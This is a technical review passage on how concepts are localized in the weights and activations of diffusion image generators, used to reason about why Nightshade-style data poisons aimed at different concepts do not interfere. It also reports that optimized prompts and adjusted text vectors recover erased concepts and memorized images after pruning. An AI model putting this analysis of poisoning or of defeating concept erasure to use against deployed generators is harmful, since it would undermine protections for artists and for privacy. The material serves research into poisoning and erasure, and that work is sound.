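In Cones, Liu and colleagues compared the parameters for the cat and the wooden pot in one value matrix and found that 2.42% of the concept neurons belonged to both. They describe the two sets as well disentangled. But if each set covered 1.32% of that matrix, the average across the attention layers, chance alone would produce an overlap of 0.66%, less than a third of the measured figure. The measured overlap would match chance only if each set covered about 4.7% of this matrix. Either way, the result doesn't suggest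 that the two subjects avoid each other's weights, which is what the strict form of parameter separation predicts.

A subject also doesn't have one fixed set of parameters. When Liu and colleagues searched for the cat and the pot together, only 53% of the parameters they found were also in the combined sets from the two separate searches. They found that both versions worked about equally well. If much of a set can be replaced with other parameters with little effect, the set is one of many possible places to make the edit.

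ConceptPrune has no comparable figure for two artists or two objects, but its appendix compares Van Gogh's style with the objects in the paintings. Removing the Van Gogh weights erased the style and left the object, while removing the other high-scoring weights, which scored higher on the plain prompts, distorted the object and left the style. The two sets share no weights by definition, since a weight can't score higher on both kinds of prompt. The different effects seen in the pictures are better evidence, and they support some separation between a style and the objects drawn in it. That is a broader distinction than the one between two styles or two objects.

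There are reasons to expect two artists' sets of weights to overlap by more than chance. A large weight scores high on almost any prompt. Also, "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" differs from "a cat" partly because it describes a painting, so some of the selected weights may be used for paintings in general. The main tests would not have revealed this overlap, because they measured how well the model drew the erased artist and everyday COCO scenes, but not the other four artists.

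### What else disappears

Chavhan and colleagues report that erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, also erased a few related dog breeds. The average of 80.4% for preserved objects doesn't reflect this damage, because the English springer is the only dog among the ten classes. The others include a church, a parachute and a chain saw. The damage from Nightshade's poisons also reaches concepts close in meaning to the target.

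Chavhan's group also warns that erasing very many objects may reduce overall image quality. To erase several objects at once, the group removes every weight that belongs to any of their sets. If each set held 3% of the weights in the searched matrices and none overlapped, erasing 33 concepts would remove 99% of those weights. If the sets were random, erasing 100 concepts would remove 95%. A model could still work after a hundred such erasures only if the sets overlapped heavily. Measuring how fast the combined set grows as objects are added would therefore be a direct test of parameter separation that takes little compute.

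However, pruning a weight removes it for every concept that uses it, whereas the training in poisoning can change shared weights in ways that cancel out for other concepts, as in the weak form. The loss of dog breeds therefore shows that the breeds share weights, but a less destructive edit to the same weights might have preserved the breeds.

### Layers that serve every concept of a kind

Some researchers look for whole layers instead of individual weights. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used causal tracing on Stable Diffusion. They added noise to the vector for a term such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture no longer reflected it. Then they copied one layer's activations from an undisturbed run into the disturbed one. They counted the layer as causal if this made the picture match the prompt again.

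In the denoising network, they found causal layers in many places, and different ones for different kinds of information. The first self-attention layer, for example, was causal for style but not for objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, they found only one causal layer, the first, and it was causal for objects, styles, colours and actions.

So the text encoder localizes concepts strongly, but all to the same layer, which means it doesn't separate them, at least by layer. The group erased ten concepts with one edit to this layer and, in another test, fifty artists' styles. Many edits can evidently share one weight matrix, as the associative-memory account predicts. But poisons normally can't change the text encoder, so this layer can't explain how they coexist.

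In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) tested the denoising network differently. They gave most cross-attention layers the full prompt, "a house in the style of Van Gogh", but gave a few neighbouring layers a version without the artist's name. If the style disappeared, those few layers controlled it. People compared 132 pairs of pictures and confirmed the expected change in about 93%.

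| Model | Layers that control style | Layers that control objects |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2, starting at layer 8 | 2, starting at layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 3, starting at layer 8 | 3, starting at layer 8 |
| SDXL (70 cross-attention layers) | 3, starting at layer 45 | 5, starting at layer 15 |

The earlier study had found that most cross-attention layers weren't causal. The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Causal tracing tests whether one layer can bring a concept back after the prompt has lost it, while the later test checks whether withholding the concept from a few layers is enough to remove it. A layer can be needed to carry information without being able to restore the picture on its own.

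In SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, different layers control styles and objects. This could make Nightshade's pair of poisons, one for an object and one for a style, especially unlikely to interfere with each other. However, a poison's training examples can change every layer of the denoising network, and in Stable Diffusion 2.1 the same three layers control both styles and objects.

Concepts of the same kind share layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same two layers control Van Gogh, Monet and the other styles in the study. Those layers also control style in OpenJourney, a version of the model fine-tuned on pictures from Midjourney. The locations therefore seem to depend more on the network's design than on what it has learned.

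Basu and colleagues then looked for individual styles inside these layers. They ranked the outputs of the key and value matrices by how much each one changed between prompts with and without a style. Switching off 50 to 100 of the 1,280 outputs removed the style. Switching off more also made the pictures worse, and they suggest that some of the outputs that carry style also carry other visual information.

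If each style needs 50 of the matrix's 1,280 outputs, only 25 styles fit without overlap, and if each needs 100, only 12 fit. Stable Diffusion could draw at least fifty artists' styles, since the 2023 study erased that many from it. If each of those fifty needed 50 outputs, each output would be used by about two styles on average. Each output has its own weights in the matrix, so styles that share an output also share weights.

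DeepFloyd, an image generator with a different text encoder, is an exception because its controlling layers depended on the individual prompt. They started at layer 6 for "The British Monarch" and at layer 12 for "The President of the United States". This result comes closest to separate locations for separate concepts, but we can't infer from two examples how many distinct locations there are. The group also couldn't edit DeepFloyd successfully at these locations. It attributes the failure to the text encoder spreading information about a subject over several words' vectors, when the editing formula changes the response to only one of them.

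Transformer-based generators vary too. Zarei, Basu and colleagues studied three of them (PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA) in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025). For each concept, they ranked the network's blocks (groups of layers) by how strongly the concept's words influenced the picture there. They then gave the top-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, for example replacing "the Batman" with "a character", and checked whether the concept was still visible.

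Most concepts sat in a narrow set of blocks in SANA but were spread more widely in PixArt-α. In FLUX, withholding the words from a few blocks removed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities much more effectively than animals. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to remove the styles of about 80% of the artists, but Picasso typically took six to eight and Van Gogh about twelve. A single number for how much of a model one concept occupies would therefore be misleading, even within one model and one kind of concept.

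Animal concepts may be more spread out in FLUX because animals share many visible parts, but these measurements can't confirm that. If that is the reason, "dog" would be among the harder concepts to edit without side effects. A block contains millions of weights, so two concepts that depend on the same block could still use different weights.

### Memorized images

The most precise localization results concern single training images, not concepts. Image generators sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly when given its caption. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) studied 500 captions that cause this in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some reproduced the whole picture, and others only its general layout.

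The NeMo method looks for neurons in the value matrices of the cross-attention layers that respond much more strongly to a caption than to ordinary captions. It switches these neurons off until the copying stops. Then it switches them back on, first by layer and then one at a time, to identify the ones the model needs for copying.

For exact copies, a median of four neurons remained, and in 28 cases only one did. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the similarity between the generated and original pictures from 0.83 to 0.09, where 1 is the highest possible score. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. Even with 750 of the identified neurons switched off, the model's pictures for COCO captions were about as good as before.

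But some of these neurons were involved in copying many images, one for pictures of people and another for podcast covers. Together, these two neurons accounted for 17% of the captions that produced exact copies. So even very small sets of neurons can overlap, and here they overlapped among images of the same kind.

Hintersdorf and colleagues also point out that the neurons only trigger the copying, which other parts of the network then carry out. A single number from a value matrix can't contain a detailed picture. Stopping the copying by turning off these neurons therefore doesn't show that the picture was stored in them.

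Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, used nearly the same scoring method as ConceptPrune and found much more sharing. They drew ten groups of ten captions from the same collection of 500 and searched for the weights behind each group. For every group, the search selected less than 1% of the weights in the matrices it covered, and the selected sets were very similar. Two random sets of that size would share about 0.5% of their union.

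Weights that the researchers found with ten captions also reduced copying for the captions they had left out, whichever ten they started with. Stable Diffusion 2.0 gave similar results. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that each memorized image has its own weights.

However, the experiment probably overstates the sharing. Searching with ten captions at a time tends to find weights that matter to several of them and can miss weights specific to one image. The search used an empty prompt for comparison, so some selected weights may respond to text in general. The collection also contains many similar items, such as the podcast covers, which could have appeared in several groups.

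### Removing the weights does not always remove the image

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, a team that includes all five of NeMo's developers, tested whether pruned models had really lost their memorized images in *Finding Dori* (2026). They searched for inputs that would reproduce a given image by adjusting the text vectors directly instead of using captions. They counted an image as recoverable if at least one of ten generated pictures was a close copy.

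| Pruning method | Images recoverable with the original caption | Images recoverable with adjusted text vectors |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| The scoring method used in ConceptPrune | 0% | 72% |

An adjusted input might in principle encode the image itself, with the model only decoding it. To rule this out, the group ran the same search on images the model had not memorized and recovered at most 2% of them. Reproducing an arbitrary image took more than 500 adjustment steps, while the test allowed only 50. Most of the memorized images must therefore have remained in the weights left after pruning.

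The group then tested whether the pruning methods always select the same weights for a given image. It found 100 different inputs that reproduced a single image, ran the methods on each, and measured the overlap between the selections as a share of their union. With ConceptPrune's scoring method, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. With NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and higher in later layers, mainly because NeMo found no neurons in several of them, which the measure counts as perfect agreement.

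The weights identified from inputs for different images overlapped about as much as those identified from inputs for the same image. Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization isn't local, but the result could also be evidence that images share weights. If each image had its own weights, the overlap should be far higher for two inputs for the same image than for inputs for two different images. An overlap near 0.6 between different images would also be far above chance. This reading fits the shared weights that Chavhan's group found. Both methods would be detecting weights that many memorized images use, plus others that vary with the input, but hardly any that belong to only one image.

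NeMo searches value matrices in cross-attention layers, whereas ConceptPrune searches feed-forward matrices. Each can stop the copying by changing only the matrices it searches. Both kinds of matrix must therefore contain weights that the copying depends on when the model receives the original caption, but neither result shows where the image is stored.

Pruning 10% of the weights instead of 1% made the images disappear, but it badly damaged the model's general ability to generate images. Fine-tuning all the parameters worked better. It left only 2% of the images recoverable, and FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, failed. This suggests that the changes had to be widespread, though a different small edit might have succeeded.

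### A memorized image is not a concept

These results on single images don't transfer directly to concepts such as "dog". A memorized image usually comes from one picture that occurred many times in the training data with the same caption, and the model produces it whatever noise it starts from. The model learns the concept "dog" from many different pictures, has to draw dogs in any setting, and relies on features such as fur and legs that other animals also have. In an example from Kowalczuk and colleagues, a model should still be able to draw cars after one memorized photograph of a car is removed, but not after the concept is erased.

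They also showed that methods designed to erase concepts can fail to remove memorized images. Their adjusted inputs still recovered 97% of the memorized images after one standard concept-erasure method and 98% after another.

The difference could bias the evidence in either direction. A fixed picture with one caption seems the easiest thing for a network to store in a few neurons, so concepts are probably less localized than NeMo's results suggest. But frequent repetition may give the model many ways to produce the same picture, which would make a memorized image unusually hard to remove.

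Concepts can also partly survive pruning. Chavhan and colleagues tested ConceptPrune against prompts that other researchers' software had optimized to recover erased concepts. The prompts recovered Van Gogh's style in 2% of attempts, churches in 22%, parachutes in 34% and nudity in 65%. Earlier erasure methods mostly did worse. So the pruned weights may include nearly everything the model needs for some concepts, while for others only ordinary prompts depend on them.

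### Whether finding a concept predicts where to edit it

Many localization studies check their results by editing the location they found and confirming that the model's behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a study of language models, argues that this check is too weak. Other locations might have worked just as well, so a successful edit doesn't show that the location was necessary or the best place to edit. It also doesn't show that stronger localization leads to better edits.

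Some of the image studies go further than this minimum. NeMo's comparison with random neurons shows that the choice of neurons matters. Basu and colleagues applied the same edit to the text encoder layers that causal tracing had rejected, and none of those edits worked, so localization did predict where editing would succeed in that case. But the sets that Cones found were partly interchangeable, and pruning either value matrices or feed-forward matrices could stop a model from copying an image.

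A poisoner can't choose which weights training changes, and these may include weights that no search would link to the concept. Even if "dog" and "fantasy art" shared no essential weights, their poisons could overlap elsewhere in the network. One could check this by measuring how much of a poison's weight change falls in the weights that a search finds for the same concept in the unpoisoned model.

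Model owners can choose which blocks to edit, and limiting an edit to certain blocks seems to reduce interference. Zarei and colleagues added new subjects or removed existing ones by fine-tuning only the blocks they had identified for each concept. This damaged related and unrelated concepts less than fine-tuning every block did. Such a restriction can help even when concepts share some weights, because the weights left unchanged can't carry the edit's effects to other concepts.

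## Studies of internal activations

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the vectors that its layers pass to one another, change with each prompt and denoising step. Researchers can therefore study which activation patterns appear when a model generates a dog, instead of which weights it needs to generate one. If "dog" and "fantasy art" produce different patterns, that might explain why poisons targeting the two concepts don't interfere with each other.

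Each entry of an activation vector tends to respond to many unrelated concepts, as expected under superposition, so single entries do little to distinguish concepts. Researchers usually separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

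Let x be a layer's activation vector at one place in the unfinished picture. The autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths z and then rebuilds x from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vectors d₁ to d_m are the dictionary, which usually has many times more features than x has entries, and b is a vector that all the reconstructions share. In the standard version, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, training minimizes

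‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first term, the reconstruction error, keeps the code faithful to the original vector. The dictionary is so large that this term alone would allow endless ways to rebuild x, most of them using thousands of features at once. The second term, the sparsity penalty, grows with feature activity, so training favours combinations with few active features. λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity.

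Many studies of diffusion models replace the penalty with a fixed rule that keeps the k largest feature strengths at each position and sets the rest to zero. A typical dictionary has 20,480 features for vectors with 1,280 entries, and k is 32. This rule makes the code sparse regardless of the model's internal structure.

### When concepts appear during generation

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with a dictionary of 5,120 features. They named a feature after an object if it was active where that object appeared in finished pictures. Several features often responded to the same object.

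The features at the first denoising step already predicted a picture's rough layout, when the model's estimate of the picture still showed nothing recognizable. The group then tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture by strengthening all the features labeled with its name there and weakening them elsewhere. Across ten objects, this worked 80% of the time at the first step, 35% in the middle and 23% at the end, compared with 25% by chance.

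By contrast, adding a single style feature everywhere worked best in the middle of generation, when it made 93% of pictures more similar to the target style and mostly left objects in place. Adding it early rearranged the picture without giving it the style. Strengthening an object's features in the middle of generation also had side effects, in one example turning a teacup into a book.

The denoising network uses the same weights at every step, and training updates them on examples from all noise levels, so two concepts that matter at different times can still depend on the same weights. The model seems to settle where objects go before it settles style, but this difference in timing does not show that Nightshade's pair of poisons affect separate weights.

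### Removing one concept at a time

Attempts to erase concepts give more direct evidence about interference. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that the makers of the UnlearnCanvas benchmark had fine-tuned on 50 styles and 20 objects. They scored each feature by its share of all feature activity on prompts with a concept, minus its share on prompts without it. They then picked the top scorers, which came to one feature per style at each denoising step and an average of 1.9 per object.

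The concept-erasure method multiplies the strength of a concept's features by a negative number, which reverses the features rather than switching them off. It leaves the diffusion model's weights unchanged.

*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) used the same model and a similar intervention, but trained the autoencoder with labels. One added loss term trains an assigned feature to be active whenever its concept is in the prompt, and another penalizes correlation between object features and style features. Each of the 70 concepts then has a single feature.

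The table shows how often a classifier failed to find the erased concept and how often it still recognized the others. For comparison, it includes SalUn, which fine-tunes a selected subset of the weights.

| Method and target | Erased concept not recognized | Others of the same kind recognized | Concepts of the other kind recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, one style | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
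| SAEmnesia, one style | 96.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| SalUn, one style | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| SAeUron, one object | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| SAEmnesia, one object | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| SalUn, one object | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

Styles can be separated almost perfectly from each other and from objects, but objects can't be separated as cleanly. When SAeUron erased an object by changing one or two features, the classifier failed to recognize the style in almost a quarter of the pictures. Classifier error can't explain most of these failures, since the classifier recognized the style 99.6% of the time after SalUn erased an object by changing weights. So for objects, changing weights did less collateral damage than changing features.

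Part of the reason may be that SAeUron intervened more strongly on objects, multiplying their features by as much as −30, compared with −1 for style features. SAEmnesia needed smaller multipliers for objects and preserved styles better.

The damage grew when Cassano and colleagues erased several objects together. With SAEmnesia, recognition of the remaining concepts averaged about 90% after one object was erased and 61% after nine. With SAeUron, it was 48% after nine. These interventions are fixed and were not optimized jointly, so the numbers don't apply to poisons, but they show side effects accumulating even when each concept has its own feature.

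Some of the damage comes from features shared by several concepts. In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that using SAeUron to erase cartoon-style dogs also degraded cartoon-style flowers. They point out that the training objective encourages this sharing, because one feature for a common attribute helps reconstruct many vectors with few active features. Their method adds a loss term that pushes different concepts' codes apart.

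### One concept, many features

Finding one feature per style is not strong evidence that the diffusion model stores styles separately, because the autoencoders in those tests learned from prompts that combined only 20 objects and 50 styles. With 20,480 features available for 70 concepts, at least some features were likely to match a style.

The result looks different with more varied training data. To remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, researchers trained autoencoders on activations from 30,000 everyday COCO captions. SAeUron needed to change 205 features. SAEmnesia, which used labels in training, changed only two and removed more nudity. A detector found 9 exposed body parts in its test pictures, compared with 18 for SAeUron and 743 for the unmodified model. The number of features per concept therefore depends heavily on the autoencoder's training and can't be treated as a fact about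 the diffusion model.

The same goes for side effects. Cywiński and Deja trained one autoencoder on only half of the styles. When they erased a style from that half, the classifier recognized the other styles 99% of the time. When they used the autoencoder to erase styles outside that half from the same diffusion model, erasure worked only 51% of the time, and recognition of the other styles fell to 67%.

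They also tried to identify the object in a picture from SAE features alone. One or two high-scoring features were enough for high accuracy at most denoising steps. But the same number of randomly chosen features also did much better than guessing, which they take as a sign that the autoencoder learned meaningful features. This result also means that information about each object is spread well beyond the features the method selects.

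In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how concepts are spread across features in image generators that take no text prompts and produce faces, dogs or churches. Their dictionary for faces had 65,536 features. They trained a linear map to find the features that contribute most to a concept such as smiling, then tested how well those features predict whether a face shows it. Across five concepts, the best single feature was right 66% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using sixteen features raised this to between 82% and 99%.

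They also edited faces by amplifying the best feature, and divided the change in the intended attribute by the average change in other attributes. The ratio was 4.5 for smiling but only 1.06 for a big nose, so the nose edit altered other attributes about as much as it altered the nose. Amplifying more features lowered the ratio for smiling. The additional features evidently helped predict a smile but also affected other parts of the face.

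Close concepts remain hard to separate even with labels. In SAeUron, cats and dogs shared their most active feature at ten denoising steps, and the main version of SAEmnesia did no better. Three other versions of SAEmnesia removed the overlap entirely. But after erasing an object, two of them preserved styles in only 42% and 58% of pictures, and the third left the erased object recognizable a third of the time.

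### What random dictionaries can do

A sparse autoencoder is designed on the assumption of superposition and trained to produce a sparse code, so a sparse code is weak evidence about the model unless we know it would look different if the features were meaningless.

Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data, where they knew the true features. Each 100-dimensional vector combined about 20 of 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced 71% of the variance in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the features they recovered were the most frequent ones. Most concepts in image datasets are rare, so an autoencoder trained on ordinary captions would be most likely to miss them.

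The group then compared ordinary autoencoders on language models with ones whose dictionary vectors had to stay close to their random starting directions. One test tried to change a single fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, while keeping other facts the same, such as the language people speak there. The average of the success rates on these two goals was 0.72 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.73 for the nearly random one.

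The comparison is slightly weaker evidence against the dictionary than it seems, because the restricted vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with their starting directions, which leaves room for a learned component of 0.6. Raising the requirement to 0.95 lowered the score to 0.68, and fixing the directions completely lowered it to about 0.56. So learning helps, but a good score on a targeted edit doesn't establish that the dictionary contains the model's own concepts. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, which may be part of why edits along them do so little harm elsewhere.

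*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses a different control: autoencoders trained on language models with random weights. In many settings, these scored about as well on reconstruction and automatic measures of interpretability as autoencoders for trained models. However, according to *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the features from random models tend to be simple, such as a response to one particular word. An artistic style is more abstract than that, so these results don't show that style features in diffusion models are illusory.

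Studies of diffusion models need their own version of these controls. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active in a fixed corner or along an edge whatever the picture showed. They suspect that the autoencoder uses these to fill its quota of k active features when there are too few meaningful ones. Their dictionaries also captured only 36% to 78% of the variance in the activations, so the features leave out much of what the layers pass on.

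### From sparse activations to separate weights

Suppose that the features were real, and that "dog" and "fantasy art" had none in common. Their weights could still be the same. The next matrix W receives the full vector x, not the list z, and computes

Wx = Wb + z₁Wd₁ + z₂Wd₂ + …

The entries of a dictionary vector are generally all nonzero, so each feature uses every column of W. Features also share the weights that produced x. A training step on a poisoned dog picture adjusts every column of W that multiplies a nonzero entry of x, even if only a few features are active.

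Sparse activity can limit how much changing one concept affects another. As in the formula for a single edit, if the edited concept has activation x, another concept with activation x′ receives a share of the change that depends on the similarity of x and x′. For example, suppose each activation is a vector with 1,280 entries, formed by adding 32 equally strong features in random directions. Two such vectors typically have a similarity of about 0.03 if they share no features and about 0.5 if they share 16. Each vector has 32 active features in both cases, so interference depends on how many features the concepts share and hardly at all on how few are active.

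The vector b adds to the overlap. An autoencoder subtracts it before extracting features, but it remains in every input to W. If b were as long as the rest of the activation and perpendicular to it, two concepts with no common features would still have a similarity of about 0.5. The sparsity of the code doesn't remove this shared component, though training on clean pictures can compensate for it.

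A supporter of the separation hypothesis could reply that this matters little. Two poisons can coexist even if their concepts share parameters, as long as changing one concept leaves the other alone, and the style results show that such changes exist.

This reply is good and fits the weak form well, but it shows only that a harmless change is possible, and poisoning may not produce one. Cywiński and Deja chose which features to alter, and they altered a feature only where it was more active than average, so the activations for other concepts were unchanged wherever that feature was less active. Poisoning changes weights that process every input, without any such condition, and training determines the direction of the change. The reply is weakest for objects, because altering even hand-picked features for them damaged styles.

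One could check what a real poison does by running the same prompts through clean and poisoned copies of a model and encoding both sets of activations with the same autoencoder. If the dog poison acts only through dog features, the strengths of the seashell features and the part of the activations that the autoencoder can't reconstruct should be the same in both copies.

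## Deliberate edits: merging, erasing and rewriting many concepts

Deliberate edits are better evidence than poisoning of how many changes a model can hold, because researchers can choose which weights change and which outputs must stay the same. A poisoned model may fail because of bad training data long before it reaches that limit. Some researchers have added together weight changes that they trained separately, and others have erased or rewritten hundreds of concepts in one calculation.

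### Adding separately trained changes

People who want a model to draw one particular person or pet often fine-tune it with a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The original matrix W stays fixed, and training produces an addition to it:

ΔW = ABᵀ

Here A and B are narrow matrices with r columns each. If W has 320 rows and 768 columns and r is 20, the adapter has 21,760 numbers to train, while W has 245,760. Multiplying an input x by Bᵀ reduces it to 20 numbers, and A converts those into a change in the output. Although the adapter is small, adding ABᵀ to W generally changes every weight in W.

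To put two subjects into one model, one can add both products to W. For an input x from a prompt about subject 1, the merged layer returns

Wx + A₁B₁ᵀx + A₂B₂ᵀx

The last term is an unwanted contribution from subject 2. *Orthogonal Adaptation for Modular Customization of Diffusion Models* (2023) calls this crosstalk. It can blend the two subjects or make one disappear. If subjects naturally occupied separate weights, there would be no crosstalk and plain addition would work.

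The paper tested this with 12 people. It trained a separate change for each person, merged each with two others chosen at random, and measured how often face-recognition software found the right person in the generated pictures.

| Method | Before merging | After merging three people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapters, added | 68.3% | 9.8% |
| Custom Diffusion (cross-attention only) | 50.4% | 40.8% |
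| Mix-of-Show adapters, added | 72.8% | 70.6% |
| Mix-of-Show adapters, merged by further optimization | 72.8% | 71.7% |
| Orthogonal Adaptation | 74.0% | 74.5% |

With ordinary adapters, merging three people was enough to lose nearly all of them. The paper explains that adapters for similar subjects, such as people, tend to make very similar weight changes, but it gives no general figure for that similarity.

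Orthogonal Adaptation fixes each B in advance by taking random columns from one large orthogonal matrix, and trains only A. With 20 columns out of 768, two adapters share about half a column on average, so their changes are nearly perpendicular. Some crosstalk remains because subject 1's inputs vary in too many directions to all be perpendicular to B₂'s columns. A random set of 20 directions would contain about 2.6% of the squared length of a typical 768-entry input.

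This constraint was hardly needed for three people. *Mix-of-Show* (2023) doesn't use it, and simply adding its adapters together lowered its score by about two percentage points. Its adapters store much of what is specific to each person in learned word vectors, which probably explains most of its advantage over ordinary adapters. Different word vectors give the cross-attention matrices different keys, and under the associative-memory account this should matter more than making the weight changes perpendicular.

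The constraint seems to matter more in larger merges. *Orthogonal Adaptation for Modular Customization of Diffusion Models* shows example pictures in which faces soon lose their identity as more adapters are merged without the constraint. Two people can also lose their identities if their adapters use the same B. If concepts naturally occupied separate parameters, the constraint would have been unnecessary in both cases. The constraint can also keep only a limited number of adapters strictly apart. Some layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 take inputs with only 320 entries, so at most 16 adapters of 20 columns each could avoid sharing a column there.

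Generating several of the merged people in one picture is harder still. Prompts that name more than one person usually produce incoherent hybrids, and methods that assign each person to a region of the image still sometimes omit someone or mix up their features. Nightshade's impressionist cat, which combined an object with a style, avoided this difficulty.

Research on classifiers describes more exactly what a successful merge requires. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco and colleagues called the weight change from fine-tuning on one task a "task vector". They found that the vectors for different tasks were typically close to perpendicular, and that adding several to one model could make it good at several tasks. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined weight disentanglement as the condition that adding a task's vector affects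 the model's output only on that task's inputs. Perpendicular task vectors alone don't guarantee this.

### Merging a hundred adapters

In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) merged far more adapters to erase celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They first edited the cross-attention matrices so that the other words in a prompt no longer carried traces of the celebrity's name. Then they trained one adapter per celebrity to suppress attention to the name itself. They erased 100 celebrities and checked 100 others with face-recognition software.

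| Version | Erased celebrities recognized | Other celebrities recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| First edit only, no adapters | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| Adapters merged by weighted average | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| Adapters merged by solving for one matrix | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| The same, with adapters trained mainly on late denoising steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

The paper's formula takes a weighted average of the 100 adapters, with weights that add up to one. If the weights were equal, each celebrity's own adapter kept only a hundredth of its strength, which should have been far too little to erase anyone. Yet almost nobody remained recognizable, so the other 99 adapters must have caused most of the erasure. The adapters evidently had much the same effect on every celebrity, including the ones they were supposed to leave alone.

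To reduce this interference, Lu and colleagues solved for a single matrix that changes the output for each erased name as that name's own adapter would and leaves the output for other text unchanged. This nearly doubled recognition of the other celebrities. Training mainly on late denoising steps also helped. In the early steps, portraits of Paul Walker and Paul Wesley are still vague faces, so an edit at that stage affects both.

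### The closed-form edit and its preservation term

The most common way to edit many concepts is to calculate new cross-attention matrices directly. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, choose the matrix W that minimizes

Σ ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the concepts to edit. Each has a text vector cᵢ and a new value vᵢ*, which for an erased artist is the old matrix's output for "art". The second sum, the preservation term, covers concepts whose outputs should stay the same. Setting the derivative to zero gives

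W − W_old = R C_Eᵀ (C_E C_Eᵀ + C_P C_Pᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of C_E and C_P are the edited and preserved text vectors, and R holds the differences between the new and old values. This is the corrected edit formula from associative memories, applied to many concepts together. The method, UCE, does this for both the key and the value matrices and takes less than a minute.

An earlier method, TIME, penalized changes in all directions equally and didn't protect particular concepts. Gandikota and colleagues compared it with UCE on 35 professions, many of which Stable Diffusion draws mostly as one gender. Editing "doctor" to include more women could also change "teacher". The average imbalance (0 means an even split) was 0.67 originally and 0.44 after TIME. Adding the preservation term to TIME reduced it to 0.31. UCE reached 0.22 by adjusting the professions repeatedly and moving each one to the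 preserved list once it was balanced.

Erasing ten ordinary objects required no such protection. Before editing, a classifier recognized the objects in 78.2% of pictures. When the group erased one object at a time without preserving any others, it recognized the erased object in 2.6% of pictures and the nine others in 79.8%. Erasing all ten together lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions only from 31.32 to 31.02. Edits to objects as different as a church, a fish and a golf ball evidently interfere very little with each other at this scale.

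Artists interfere more. The group erased 10 artists while preserving varying numbers of others, then checked the effect on 100 artists it had neither erased nor preserved. It had to preserve at least 500 artists to keep that effect close to zero. If each artist had separate weights and the edit changed only those, the group wouldn't need to preserve any others explicitly. But the formula usually changes every weight in the matrix, regardless of how the model stores artists, so these side effects show that the artists' text vectors overlap. A more selective edit might cause fewer side effects.

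### How far simultaneous edits scale

Gandikota and colleagues took a set of 1,000 artists and erased the styles of some or all of them, each time preserving the rest. LPIPS measures how much the erasure changes a picture generated from the same prompt and starting noise, with 0 meaning no visible change.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | LPIPS | CLIP score on COCO | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
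| 0 | – | – | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 1 | 999 | 0.05 | 31.35 | 14.37 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.13 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.22 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.30 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.44 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.47 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

FID shows no change until somewhere between 100 and 500 edits, when the model collapses, but LPIPS shows that the images change from the first edit. This is what we would expect from interference if small errors accumulate in shared weights and become serious only when later layers can no longer compensate for them.

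The number of edits may not be the only cause of the collapse, because the preserved list shrinks as the erased list grows. The researchers suggest that a model needs a "critical mass of artists" to keep its general abilities. The edits' shared destination, "art", could also be responsible. A thousand text vectors can span all 768 dimensions of the text space, and a matrix that maps all of them to "art" can barely distinguish other words. Poisons with different destinations wouldn't cause this problem.

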